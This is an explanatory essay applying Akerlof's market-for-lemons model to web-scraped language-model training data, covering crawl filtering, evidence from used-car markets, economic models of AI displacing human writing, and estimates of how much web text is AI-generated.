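# Akerlof's market for lemons and web-scraped training data: does AI-generated text drive out human text and degrade later models?

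## Akerlof's market for lemons and how web text becomes training data

In a market for lemons, sellers know how good their products are and buyers cannot tell. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) that owners of good products may then withdraw until only bad ones are left. His example was used cars. In American slang, a lemon is a car whose defect the buyer discovers only after paying, and economists now use the word for any product that is worth less than it appears.

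A similar problem could arise on the web. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn largely from text that people have published online, and a growing share of that text now comes from language models. If the people who collect training text cannot tell good pages from bad ones, machine-written pages could drive out human ones, and models trained on what remains could be worse.

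Generated text is text that a language model wrote or substantially rewrote. This can include a careful translation, so generated text is not necessarily bad. The worry is mostly about filler, which is generated text with little new information, published in bulk to attract traffic or fill space. Synthetic data is different because a developer generates it for training and knows where it came from.

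AI-generated text could degrade training data in two ways. It could dilute human writing, so that every good page stays online but makes up a smaller share of the total. It could also lead human writers to stop publishing or to block the programs that copy their sites, leaving good pages missing from the training data. Only the second is adverse selection, the economists' term for a process in which the better sellers or goods leave a market, lowering the average quality of what remains. A good enough filter can undo dilution, but it can't recover the missing pages.

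### From web page to training corpus

A developer who wants web text usually starts from a crawl, an automated copy of a large part of the public web. The main open one is Common Crawl, which a foundation of the same name publishes about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the June crawl ran from June 2 to June 18 and collected 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, with about 479 million of the page addresses new to the archive. Common Crawl counted 2.14 billion pages in its August crawl. Website owners can state in a robots.txt file what crawlers may copy, but compliance is voluntary.

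Developers also use academic papers, computer code and other material, but most of the data comes from the crawl. In the training mix described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with public training data, Common Crawl pages make up 76.1% of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Developers don't train models on raw web pages, because the files are full of code, menus and advertisements. A program first has to extract the article's text. Common Crawl offers ready-made text files, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing the crawl for training, notes that most large projects extract the text from the original HTML themselves, because this gives them more control over what is kept.

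The next step is deduplication, the removal of copies. Crawlers revisit the same addresses, and many sites carry the same article, so copies can outnumber originals. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, dropped 53.2% of its documents because their addresses had already appeared, and then 14.9% of the remainder as exact copies or empty pages.

The remaining pages go through a quality filter, a program that scores them by their expected usefulness for training, regardless of who wrote them. The simplest filters apply fixed rules, such as a minimum number of words or a maximum share of symbols. These rules let through well-formed pages with little substance, so most projects add a second filter that is a small language model. *FLUX* describes existing pipelines as largely alike in their core design.

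Li, Zhou and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, processed the English pages in twelve years of Common Crawl and, in *CuraWeb* (2026), published a count for each step.

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, 2013 to 2024 | 184.9 |
| After removing exact copies | 41.4 |
| After removing spam and adult sites | 39.1 |
| After the rule-based filter | 34.2 |
| After the model-based filter | 23.2 |
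| After removing pages with nearly the same wording | 8.0 |
| After removing pages with nearly the same meaning | 6.4 |

About one document in 29 survived. Li and colleagues drew a corpus of two trillion tokens from these documents, favouring pages that scored well for content and differed from the rest. With the conventional thresholds, the rule-based filter would have kept 12.7 billion documents instead of 34.2 billion. One common rule, which requires a high share of alphabetic characters, removed pages of mathematics along with the junk. A curator is whoever makes such choices about which crawled pages enter a training corpus.

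The model-based filter comes nearest to a buyer inspecting the goods. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade 500,000 pages, trained a much smaller model to predict its grades, and ran the small model over everything. The small model grades nine qualities, including writing, coherence, completeness, knowledge and reasoning. The filter used four of the nine (writing, coherence, completeness and safety), and pages failed it mainly for garbled text, broken sentences and noise rather than factual errors. Grades for knowledge and reasoning were used only at the final selection. Other developers assess substance earlier. The filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, also scores factual accuracy and information density.

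None of the nine grades covers who or what wrote the page. To find that out, a curator needs either a detector, which estimates whether a text was machine-written, or provenance, which is checkable information about who or what made the text and when. Fluent but empty prose is therefore the most likely lemon on the web. Its form has no visible defect, and the content grades catch it only if they are good enough.

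The end product is the pretraining corpus, the filtered text on which a language model first learns to predict the next word. Bad text can do harm only in the finished model trained on this corpus. The best-known fear is model collapse, a loss of accuracy and rare content when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones.

### Akerlof's model

Akerlof began by asking why a car loses so much of its price as soon as it leaves the showroom. The usual answer was the joy of owning something new. Akerlof argued instead that nobody knows whether a new car is a lemon, but after some months its owner has a good idea and the next buyer does not. Good and bad used cars must then sell at a pooled price, the single price that buyers offer for all goods when they can judge only the average quality. This price is more than a lemon is worth but less than a good car is worth, so many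 owners of good cars keep them.

In a small example, each car has a quality x, spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. If everyone could see quality and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell.

If buyers cannot see quality and the price is p, an owner sells only if the car is worth p or less to them. At any price up to 2, the cars on offer are therefore spread evenly in quality from 0 to p, with a mean of p/2. A buyer values a car of average quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price, so the buyer does not buy. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but a buyer still values the average one at only 1.5. So no trade takes place at any positive price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

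The market unravels in steps if buyers start by assuming that every car is for sale. They expect the average quality of all cars, which is 1, and offer 1.50. Owners of cars better than 1.5 won't sell at that price, so the mean quality on offer drops to 0.75 and buyers lower their offer to 1.125. More owners of good cars then withdraw, and the next offer is about 0.84. Each round cuts the price by a quarter and drives out the best of the remaining cars.

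The collapse depends on buyers valuing a car at only 1.5 times what it is worth to its owner. If that multiple is k, then at any price p up to 2 buyers value the average car on offer at kp/2, which covers the price if k is at least 2. When k is above 2, a price of 2 brings out every car and buyers gladly pay it. When k is exactly 2, they break even. The market fails completely, even though every sale would have benefited both sides, only when k is between 1 and 2. Hidden quality therefore doesn't always cause collapse, and the whole market can survive if buyers value the goods enough.

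A version of Akerlof's model with just two qualities is easier to apply to web text because its variable is the share of bad goods. It comes from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz. A share λ of the goods are lemons. Buyers value a lemon at wL and a good item at wH, so they will pay at most λwL + (1 − λ)wH for an item of unknown quality. Owners value a good item at vH. If vH exceeds what buyers will pay, the owners of good items leave the market.

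Suppose, for illustration, that a good car is worth 10,000 dollars to its owner and 12,000 to a buyer, and a lemon is worth 5,000 to a buyer. If a share λ of the cars are lemons, buyers will pay at most 12,000 − 7,000λ. When one car in ten is a lemon, that is 11,300, and good cars still sell at a discount. Once lemons pass two sevenths of the total, about 29%, it falls below 10,000 and owners withdraw all the good cars at once. An inflow of bad goods can therefore seem merely to dilute the market for a long time before it drives out the good ones.

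Where unravelling stops depends on the spread of quality as well as the average. Suppose buyers again pay 1.5 times the mean quality on offer, and three fleets of cars each have a mean quality of 1. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, the market collapses, as above. If it is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the first offer of 1.50 is enough to keep even the owner of the best car in the market. If it is spread evenly from 0.25 to 1.75, offers fall from 1.50 and level off at 0.75, with a third of the cars still for sale.

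In those three fleets a narrower spread also means a better worst car. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) separates the two effects. In its model, buyers pay up to a fixed multiple ξ of mean quality, sellers with anything better leave, and the round repeats. If the lowest quality q0 is above zero, ξ is between 1 and 2, and qualities near the bottom are evenly spread, the mean settles at about q0/(2 − ξ). If the worst goods are worth nothing, as in Akerlof's example, ξ has to exceed 2 for the market to survive. With q0 fixed and a bell-shaped distribution that peaks above it, a wider spread lowers the level at which the mean settles. A wider spread also raises the limit on how far the mean can fall in a single round. The web has a very wide spread of quality and a bottom close to zero, so on this reasoning it starts from an unfavourable position. Filtering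 out the worst pages would help by both raising the bottom and narrowing the range.

### What the result needs

The most obvious requirement is that sellers know the quality and buyers do not. Akerlof points out that if both sides are equally uninformed and have the same estimate of each car, trade goes on much as it would with full information. The publisher of a filler site presumably knows what is on it, but how much a curator can find out has to be measured.

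Buyers must also offer one pooled price. Genesove (1993), in *Adverse Selection in the Wholesale Used Car Market*, gives a related condition that the better-informed side must not set the price, because a seller who risks not selling by holding out for a high price reveals something about the goods.

Good sellers must be able to do better by leaving the market. A car owner can keep driving the car. If a good car were useless to its owner, the owner would accept any price, and good cars would stay on the market no matter how many lemons were for sale. A writer can stop publishing, put the work behind a paywall or block crawlers from the site, and how attractive these options are depends on what the writer hoped to gain from publishing.

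A market for lemons requires that lemons be worth less to the buyer, and Genesove finds this the least obvious condition in his own case, a car auction. The dealers who buy there care about quality only so far as their customers will notice it or come back under a warranty. If customers did neither, a bad car would earn the dealer as much as a good one. A curator of training data is in much the same position, since a page is bad only if it makes a model trained on it worse. If filler turns out to train models as well as human prose does, it is not a lemon.

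Finally, there must be no credible signal of quality. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Spence showed that a signal is credible when its cost differs sufficiently between senders. Employers can learn something from a diploma, for example, if able people find it easier to earn. But if every filler site can add a badge to its pages for free, the badge doesn't help a curator judge quality.

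The phrase "drive out" comes from Gresham's law, an older idea that bad money drives out good. When a worn or debased coin buys as much as a sound one, people spend the bad coin and keep the good one. Akerlof called his own result a modified reappearance of the law, though he judged the analogy "instructive, but not complete." He noted that good and bad cars sell at the same price because buyers cannot tell them apart, whereas both parties to a payment can presumably tell good coins from bad.

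If curators cannot tell filler from good text, they have a lemons problem, and better information would ease it. If they can tell but still treat the two alike, because sorting costs too much or they have no way to reward better pages, the problem is closer to Gresham's law, and even a perfect detector would change little until someone acted on its results.

Akerlof lists institutions that develop to counter the problem of lemons. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying. Chains work in the same way, and Akerlof observes that chain restaurants in the United States cluster along highways between cities, where the customers are strangers who do not know the local cooks. Licences and diplomas certify doctors, lawyers and barbers, and he adds that to some degree even the Nobel Prize serves this purpose. Merchants who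 are skilled at identifying quality can also live off the difference between what sellers ask and what buyers would pay for goods they could trust. The curator of a training corpus does a similar job. Akerlof also warns that institutions large enough to vouch for quality can gather power, "with ill consequences of their own."

### Tests on real used cars

Akerlof said he chose the car market for its clarity rather than its realism. Economists have since tested his model against real car markets, with mixed results.

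Bond carried out the first direct test of Akerlof's theory in 1982, using pickup trucks. According to *Lemons In The Used Car Market*, he took his data from the Truck Inventory and Use Survey of the US Census of Transportation and measured quality by frequency of maintenance. If owners sell their lemons, trucks bought used should need more repairs than trucks of the same age and mileage that their first owners kept. Among trucks less than ten years old, those bought used did not need more repairs. Considering Bond's 1982 paper together with a second from 1984, Emons and Sheldon (2002) report in *The Market for Used Cars* that he did find more repairs among older trucks that had recently changed hands. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the 1982 test as finding no support for the theory.

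In the summer of 1989, Genesove went to a wholesale auction where each car spent about a minute and a half in front of the bidders and nobody could test the brakes. He compared cars sold by new-car dealers with cars sold by used-car dealers. New-car dealers take many older cars in part exchange and pass most of them on, good and bad together. Used-car dealers keep more of them to sell to their own customers, so bidders have more reason to suspect the ones they let go. If bidders reason this way, new-car dealers should get higher prices for cars that look the same. Over the whole sample of 893 cars, the difference was 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. For the oldest cars, the 1984 models, it was 17%, which shrank to 14% once he allowed the premium for cars with a single previous owner to vary by model year. Genesove called his evidence weak, which seems right.

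The Swiss evidence is stronger. Emons and Sheldon used 5,333 safety inspections of cars from 1985 in the canton of Basel-City. A privately sold car was 27% more likely to have a defect than a comparable car that came in for a routine check. A dealer-sold car was 10% less likely to have one, probably because dealers inspect and repair cars before selling them. This is roughly what we would expect if Akerlof's remedies work, though only 165 of the inspections were of privately sold cars. Emons and Sheldon concluded that the lemons problem was real but not widespread.

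Remedies also make the theory hard to test, because a market that has dealt with its lemons looks much like one that never had any. Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, studied eBay car auctions, where the problem should be severe because buyers generally bid on cars they have never seen. He argues that these auctions survive because sellers volunteer what they know. The photographs and descriptions on the auction page amount to a precise contract to deliver the car shown.

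The most detailed estimate comes from Blundell, Gu and colleagues (2026). In *Durables and lemons*, they combined the Danish register of all cars with owners' tax records for 1992 to 2009 to estimate a lemons penalty, the amount by which buyers' suspicion of the seller's motives lowers a used car's price. In the first year of ownership, the penalty is 12% of the original purchase price, on top of 19% for ordinary depreciation. In the second year it is 6%. *Can You Sell a Good Used Car?* (2026), a summary by the same economists, reports that it shrinks to almost nothing after eight or nine years, by which time any hidden flaw has probably shown itself. These figures come from a model of household behaviour fitted to the data, since nobody can observe the penalty directly. But a version of the model in which buyers know everything fits worse, because it predicts that far more households would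 trade down to a cheaper car after a loss of income than actually did.

So the penalty is substantial, and fewer nearly new cars are sold than would be otherwise, but the Danish market does not collapse. Blundell and colleagues give two reasons. Some owners want a new car and accept the loss. Others lose income and need cash, so they sell good cars as well as bad ones, which raises the average quality of the cars for sale and therefore their price. This makes the penalty smaller when incomes are less certain. In theoretical work, Hendel and Lizzeri's *Adverse Selection in Durable Goods Markets* had already added a market for new cars to Akerlof's model and found that the used-car market then never shuts down.

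Good cars stay on sale because many owners have reasons to sell that are unrelated to the car's hidden quality. Similarly, many people who write for the web would publish a page whatever a curator would pay for it. A hobbyist may be writing for other hobbyists, for example, and a statistics office has to publish its figures.

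## Who sells, who buys and what is paid when the web is scraped

If the web is a market for lemons, its writers and publishers are the sellers and curators are the buyers, though the buyers usually pay nothing. According to *Market Design for AI* (2026), a paper on how such a market might work, AI companies have so far acquired human writing by scraping it, largely without the creators' consent and without paying or crediting them. Some large publishers now sell licences, but a curator who works from a crawl pays neither the author of a careful essay nor the owner of a filler site.

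In Akerlof's model, lemons drive out good cars by lowering the price that buyers offer. But if a curator pays writers nothing whatever the quality of their text, the curator's inability to judge that quality cannot lower what they earn.

### Akerlof's conditions applied to scraping

The first condition, that sellers know the quality and buyers do not, holds only in part. The owner of a filler site knows that nobody checked the text. A curator, unlike someone buying a car, can examine the whole product before using it, but a crawl has billions of pages, so the checks must be automatic and take little computation. Someone who writes a page about beekeeping doesn't know whether it would improve a language model, and a developer who has run training experiments may be better able to judge. The lemons argument therefore applies to what the publisher does know, such as whether a person wrote the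 page and took care over it.

Scrapers pay the same price for every page, zero, so in that sense scraping has a pooled price. Unlike the pooled price in Akerlof's model, it doesn't change with average quality.

It is less clear that good sellers gain by leaving. The owner of a good car who refuses a low offer still has the car, but a writer still has the page even after a curator copies it. One more copy costs the writer almost nothing, so even a price of zero is no reason to withhold it. The writer does have a reason if the copy later does them harm. *Market Design for AI* points out that people have much less reason to invest in good work if companies can take human work for free and use it to produce something that largely replaces it. A writer may then block crawlers or stop writing. But that is a response to competition from a useful product, and it would happen even if curators could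 see the quality of every page perfectly, so it is not a lemons problem.

The remaining conditions are that lemons are worth less to the buyer and that sellers of good products have no credible way to signal quality. Neither depends on payment, so both could hold for scraping, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### A buyer who pays and a buyer who does not

Suppose curators did have to buy their pages. A human page is worth 10 to a curator and costs 8 to supply. A filler page is worth 2 and costs 1. If a share h of pages is human and curators cannot tell which, they will pay at most 10h + 2(1 − h), or 2 + 8h, for any page. Human writers cover their costs only if the price is at least 8, so they stay only if h is at least 0.75. Filler publishers always make a profit, because the price never falls below 2.

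A high pooled price also attracts filler, which lowers the price. At h = 0.9 the price is 9.2, so a human writer makes a profit of 1.2 per page and a filler publisher makes 8.2. If filler keeps arriving until h drops below 0.75, human writers stop selling and the price falls to 2.

Akerlof observed that in such markets the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, not to the seller who provides it. In a pool of 1,000 pages, replacing one page of filler with a human page worth 8 more to the curator raises the pooled price by 0.008. The publisher spends 7 more to produce the human page and gets 0.008 more for it.

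If the price is zero, neither kind of publisher earns anything from curators, so both need another source of income. If human writers get at least 8 per page from their readers and filler publishers get at least 1 from advertising, both keep publishing, whatever the value of h.

| Human share of pages at the start | Average value of pages on offer if curators pay | Average value of pages in a free crawl |
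|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 75% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.8 |

When curators pay for pages, quality collapses as soon as the human share falls below 75%. Free copying prevents the collapse that Akerlof described. Quality instead declines steadily as the human share falls, and every human page remains available to a curator who can find it. But curators who copy for free add nothing to writers' income. If income from readers falls from 8 to 7, human writers leave even when there is no filler, although each page is worth 10 to a curator.

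### Where writers are paid

Writers earn money from subscribers and advertisers, often through visitors sent by a search engine, and many write for reputation or pleasure. If a lemons process is under way, it should appear in this market for readers and advertising. A reader choosing between search results sees only a title and a line or two of text, and an advertiser who pays by the visit pays the same for filler as for a good page. If the search engine cannot rank the good pages higher, filler takes a growing share of the visits, and people who write for a living eventually stop or move behind a paywall. Web crawls then collect a larger share of filler.

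The designer Frank Chimero, in *Selling Lemons*, argues that search results and social media feeds are already lemons markets, and that many people with good ideas have moved to newsletters or stopped posting. His essay has no measurements, but he looks for the problem in the right place.

Zhang and Zhang (2025) formally model a similar idea in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*. A platform decides how prominently to show each kind of content and keeps part of the advertising revenue. Producers share the rest in proportion to their exposure. If good and bad content get equal exposure, they bring in equal revenue, so the kind that is cheaper to produce is more profitable. Readers see only an unreliable sign of quality, though they can pay to check.

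Zhang and Zhang assume that AI can replace people in producing bad content but can only help them produce good content. They conclude that cheaper AI lowers the cost of bad content more than that of good content, so the supply of bad content grows and social welfare falls. The larger drop in cost also depends on AI making up a larger share of the cost of bad content than of good content, which seems plausible for filler.

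They find three reasons why the market does not correct itself:

- Producers do not bear the harm that bad content does to readers.
- The platform may earn more by promoting bad content than by removing it.
- Readers who check a claim make the information more reliable for everyone, but nobody rewards them, so too few check.

The word "pollution" fits because these are externalities, effects on other people that whoever causes them has no reason to take into account. They would exist even if quality were not hidden, because a curator with a perfect detector would still have to fetch billions of pages of filler and run the detector on them. Hidden quality adds to the harm, and in Zhang and Zhang's model each problem worsens the other, because more pollution makes the readers' sign of quality less reliable.

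### Dilution and displacement

Displacement, in which people withdraw their text or never write it, can produce the same statistics as dilution, in which filler is added. Suppose the web has 900 human pages and 100 pages of filler. If the filler grows to 8,100 pages, the human share falls from 90% to 10%. It also falls to about 10% if the filler stays at 100 pages and all but 11 of the human pages disappear.

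If both crawls go through a filter that keeps 90% of human pages and 10% of filler, each comes out half human. But the diluted web yields 810 human pages and the displaced one yields 10. Measuring how much human writing curators have lost therefore requires counting the human pages, not just estimating how much of the web is machine-written.

The displacement of human writers is adverse selection only if the better ones leave first. Chatbots can easily replace pages of dictionary definitions or unit conversions, and if the publishers of those pages gave up first, the average remaining human page might be better than before. The average would fall if newspapers with expensive reporting to protect were the first to leave.

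Unlike a used car, text can also stay available after its owner withdraws it. Deleting a website does not remove the pages that Common Crawl has already copied, and the Meituan researchers built their corpus from crawls going back to 2013. Displacement therefore reduces the supply of text about later events but cannot shrink the stock of old text. For example, a model can learn what a mortgage is from an old crawl, but it needs newer text to learn this month's interest rates.

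A company that trains AI on writers' work has more reason to keep them if their data leave when they do. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, such as a stock-photo site, that sells creators' work and also trains its own AI on it. In the model, creators who leave take their training data with them, as when a licence expires. If the platform pays nothing for the data, a creator who sells no work has no reason to stay. The platform therefore keeps the price of human work low enough for the weaker of two creators to find customers, so that it can keep her data. If it has to pay for data, it can keep her as a supplier of data even though nobody buys her work. A curator who collects text by crawling the web has no comparable reason to look after writers, because the old text stays in the archive and the curator does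 not control what writers earn from their readers.

### Cai's model of a shared data pool

New text matters to every AI developer, but no firm owns the supply. In *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), Cai, an economist at Rutgers University, asks what happens when firms that adopt AI ignore their effect on a shared pool of data. Cai lists the paper as conditionally accepted by the *Review of Financial Studies*.

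Each firm in the model has to estimate something that keeps changing, such as the demand for a product. It can employ a person, who has some public information and makes a first-hand observation. Or it can use AI, which has the same public information, an observation of its own and the full record of firms' past decisions, called the data pool. The pool often makes the AI's estimate better than the person's, but the AI's decision mostly repeats what the pool already contains, while the person's adds more new information. Both kinds of decision then enter the pool, from which the next generation of AI learns.

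Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an error. Let γ be the precision of the pool, γS that of the public information, γL that of the person's observation and γA that of the AI's. The person gives their own observation a weight of γL/(γS + γL). The AI also relies on the pool, so it gives its own observation a weight of γA/(γS + γA + γ). The new information in a decision is proportional to the square of this weight. More use of AI therefore lowers the future quality of the pool whenever γA/γL is less than (γS + γ)/γS. This condition holds even if the AI observes the world as precisely as the person does.

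When the pool is good, AI is attractive, so more firms adopt it and fewer new observations reach the pool. The pool then deteriorates, AI loses some of its advantage, and some firms go back to employing people. No firm takes its own effect on the pool into account, because that effect is negligible.

The loop can behave in three ways, depending on how good AI's own data are:

- If they are much better than human data, the economy can settle at either low or high use of AI, and a small change can tip it from one to the other. Cai compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In a simulation, a 5% fall in the cost of AI takes its use from zero to 100%.
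- If they are about as good, the economy settles at a single level.
- If they are much worse, it can swing back and forth between heavy use of AI, which spoils the data, and a return to human work. Lasting cycles also require firms to have similar labour costs.

For today's generative AI, Cai estimates that γA is 8% of γL. When AI suddenly becomes cheap in the simulation, almost every firm adopts it. Data quality then falls, and AI's share of production (not of web pages) settles at about 70% according to the paper's introduction, or about 75% in the detailed results. If AI's observations were as good as people's, its share would stay close to 100%, so the partial return to human work depends on the 8% estimate.

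That figure describes only the AI's own observation, and the data it leaves behind are worse. With Cai's parameters, an AI decision made when AI first arrives adds less than 1% as much new information to the pool as a human one. Even if the AI's observation were as good as the human's, its decision would add only about a quarter as much.

### Testing the 8%

The 8% comes from a single experiment with images. In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) had Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator, produce 900 faces and retrained it on them. They repeated this process with the retrained model, for five rounds in all. Cai reads their results as a rise of about 300% in a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, and picks the value of γA that gives the same rise in the economic model. Cai considers this choice cautious because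 two other image studies from 2023 found rises of more than 400% and 700%.

Bohacek and Farid's experiment is a weak basis for conclusions about web text. Retraining an image generator on 900 faces has little in common with training a language model on trillions of words, and the part of the experiment that Cai used had no real images in the training set. The rest of the experiment does not fit Cai's explanation. The image model collapsed by the fifth round in every mixture Bohacek and Farid tried, even when only one face in 30 was generated. In Cai's model, replacing a thirtieth of the human data would hardly matter, so a lack of new information probably did not ruin the images.

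*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, also from 2023, reports milder results. Image models trained only on generated images also broke down, but those trained on mixtures that kept the real images were often stable. One type of model stayed stable on a set of small pictures even with as many generated images as real ones, and on a set of faces as long as there were fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

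The 8% also depends on the amount of public information, γS, which Cai sets to zero for lack of evidence. With γS at zero, more use of AI lowers data quality no matter how good its observations are, so the experiment determines only the size of the damage. When Cai raises γS to 1, the estimate has to fall from 8% to 1% to reproduce the same experiment. The long-run share of AI stays near 75% only because Cai fits the model to the same collapse in both cases. Cai acknowledges that the estimate is specific to generative tasks, with the strongest evidence for images, and that models that can reason may contribute more new information.

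### Why the case for a tax reverses

In Cai's model, firms use too much AI when AI suppliers compete on price, because the firms ignore the damage to the data pool. A tax would correct this. A monopolist that plans ahead has a reason to protect the pool, since better data will make its future products easier to sell. It also raises the price to increase its profit. In the simulation, these two motives together lead it to restrict AI use too much, so the best policy is a subsidy that starts at about 11% of the price and falls to about 3%.

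Concentration alone does not produce this reversal, although the abstract attributes it to a concentrated industry. With three suppliers that consider only their current profit, Cai still recommends a tax. The model does not cover the case of several suppliers that all plan ahead, which is probably closer to the real industry. Each of them would share the benefit of a better pool with its rivals, so it would have less reason than a monopolist to protect the pool.

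Cai's model covers pollution and displacement but has no lemons problem, because the AI knows how reliable each kind of data is and weighs it correctly. Cai mentions Akerlof only to explain why the model has no market for data: quality would be hard to observe, and adverse selection might make such a market fail. *Generative AI Meets Data Quality* (Chang, Xie and Zhang, 2025) builds a growth model on a similar trade-off, in which generated data are much cheaper than real-world data but cause more errors in production.

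One paper, *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026), tries to combine lemons, paid data and model collapse. It defines a Synthetic Data Contamination Equilibrium, in which developers buy data and the prices are consistent with the share of generated data, ρ. But the paper assumes the lemons problem, subtracting a penalty of 0.30 × ρ(1 − ρ) from welfare rather than deriving it from what buyers and sellers know. The penalty is largest when half the data are generated and disappears when all of them are, although that is when Akerlof's good sellers have all gone. The formula for the best subsidy on human data is also odd, because the subsidy shrinks as collapse becomes more harmful. The paper only sketches its proofs, so it is a weak guide to real markets.

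### Why copying cannot fully replace its source

If human writing became scarce, new human writing might become more valuable, which would limit how much of it AI text displaced. This argument comes from finance, where Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that market prices cannot reflect all available information if information is costly to gather. If prices did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would gather it and prices could not reflect it.

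The economist Jiasun Li applies this to AI in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* (2024). In his model, people can create something themselves or use AI, which is cheaper but learns from what others create. The model settles with some people doing each. If everyone used AI, it would have nothing to learn from and would be worthless, so someone would do better by creating. If everyone created, AI would be nearly as good as human work and cheaper, so someone would switch to it.

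Suppose, for example, that human work is worth 10 and costs 4, that AI costs 1, and that its output is worth 10h when a share h of people create. Creating then brings a net benefit of 6 and using AI brings 10h − 1, so the two are equal when h is 0.7. If AI becomes free, h falls to 0.6. (Li's text has human creation increasing as AI gets cheaper, but his equation implies the opposite.)

The argument guarantees that h stays above zero, but h could still be very small. If AI could learn so well from a little human work that its output was worth 10 × h^0.1, only about 3% of people would create. Old crawls weaken the guarantee further, because Li assumes that AI is worthless once people stop creating, when in fact a model can still learn from the archive. In the example, if the archive alone makes AI's output worth more than 7, nobody creates anything new until the archive is sufficiently out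 of date. Li accepts that his conclusion may change if AI can learn directly from the physical world, for example through sensors, instead of from what people write about it.

Li's creators also make things for their own use and so enjoy the full value of their work, whereas professional writers need someone else to pay for it. *Market Design for AI* finds that even when AI companies buy content, a buyer with enough market power can pay too little to make good work worthwhile. In the paper's model, original work is penalized when its scarcity should earn it a premium. New human writing could therefore become more valuable to AI developers without becoming more profitable to produce.

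## How much web text is generated and where it sits

Published estimates of how much web text is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half. Four studies from 2026 span that range, and much of the difference between them comes from what they counted.

### Four estimates

The largest study covers every kind of page in Common Crawl. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from all 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, which excluded 42% of the archive's pages. They ran detectors on the text and, after correcting for the detectors' errors, estimated that 23.6% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year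 from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year afterward.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, from the US research organization Pew Research Center, reports a much lower figure for the same archive. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a single detector on 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 crawls. The detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, and 35% of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

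In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They dated each page by when it was first saved and ran an AI-text detector on its longest paragraph. By the first half of 2025, the detector classed about 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

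The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which covers only articles. Graphite, a marketing agency, took 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged three commercial detectors' verdicts on whether each was mainly AI-generated. By this measure, the AI-generated share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed close to 50% since early 2025.

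| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages with enough text | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
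| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

### Old pages and new pages

The two studies of new pages measure a flow, the text that people publish in a given month or quarter. A crawl is closer to a stock because it includes pages from long before ChatGPT. Its share of AI-generated text is therefore lower than that of new pages and takes years to catch up.

Suppose that 24% of all pages are AI-generated, that a fifth of pages disappear each year, and that half of the pages replacing them are generated. If the pages that disappear are as likely to be generated as the rest, the surviving four fifths contribute 0.8 × 24%, or 19.2%, and the new pages contribute 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. The generated share of all pages therefore rises to about 29% in a year, even though the share among new pages stays at 50%. It reaches 33% after two years and 41% after five, and approaches 50% over time.

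Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) treats the plateau in Graphite's data as a sign that the feared takeover has not happened so far. That fairly describes new articles, but a curator who uses whole crawls would still find more generated text in them every year.

The plateau is also compatible with the rapid growth in Common Crawl. The figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 11% of the stock was generated in January 2025. If about 22% of pages turned over each year and a constant 50% of new pages were generated, that share would reach 24% by August 2026. The match could be a coincidence, because Graphite counts only English articles and the crawl also contains shops, forums and other languages. If it isn't a coincidence, growth should now slow to about 6 points over the next year. If growth continues at 8 points a year, that would suggest that the generated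 share of new pages is still rising, or that site owners are using AI to rewrite old ones.

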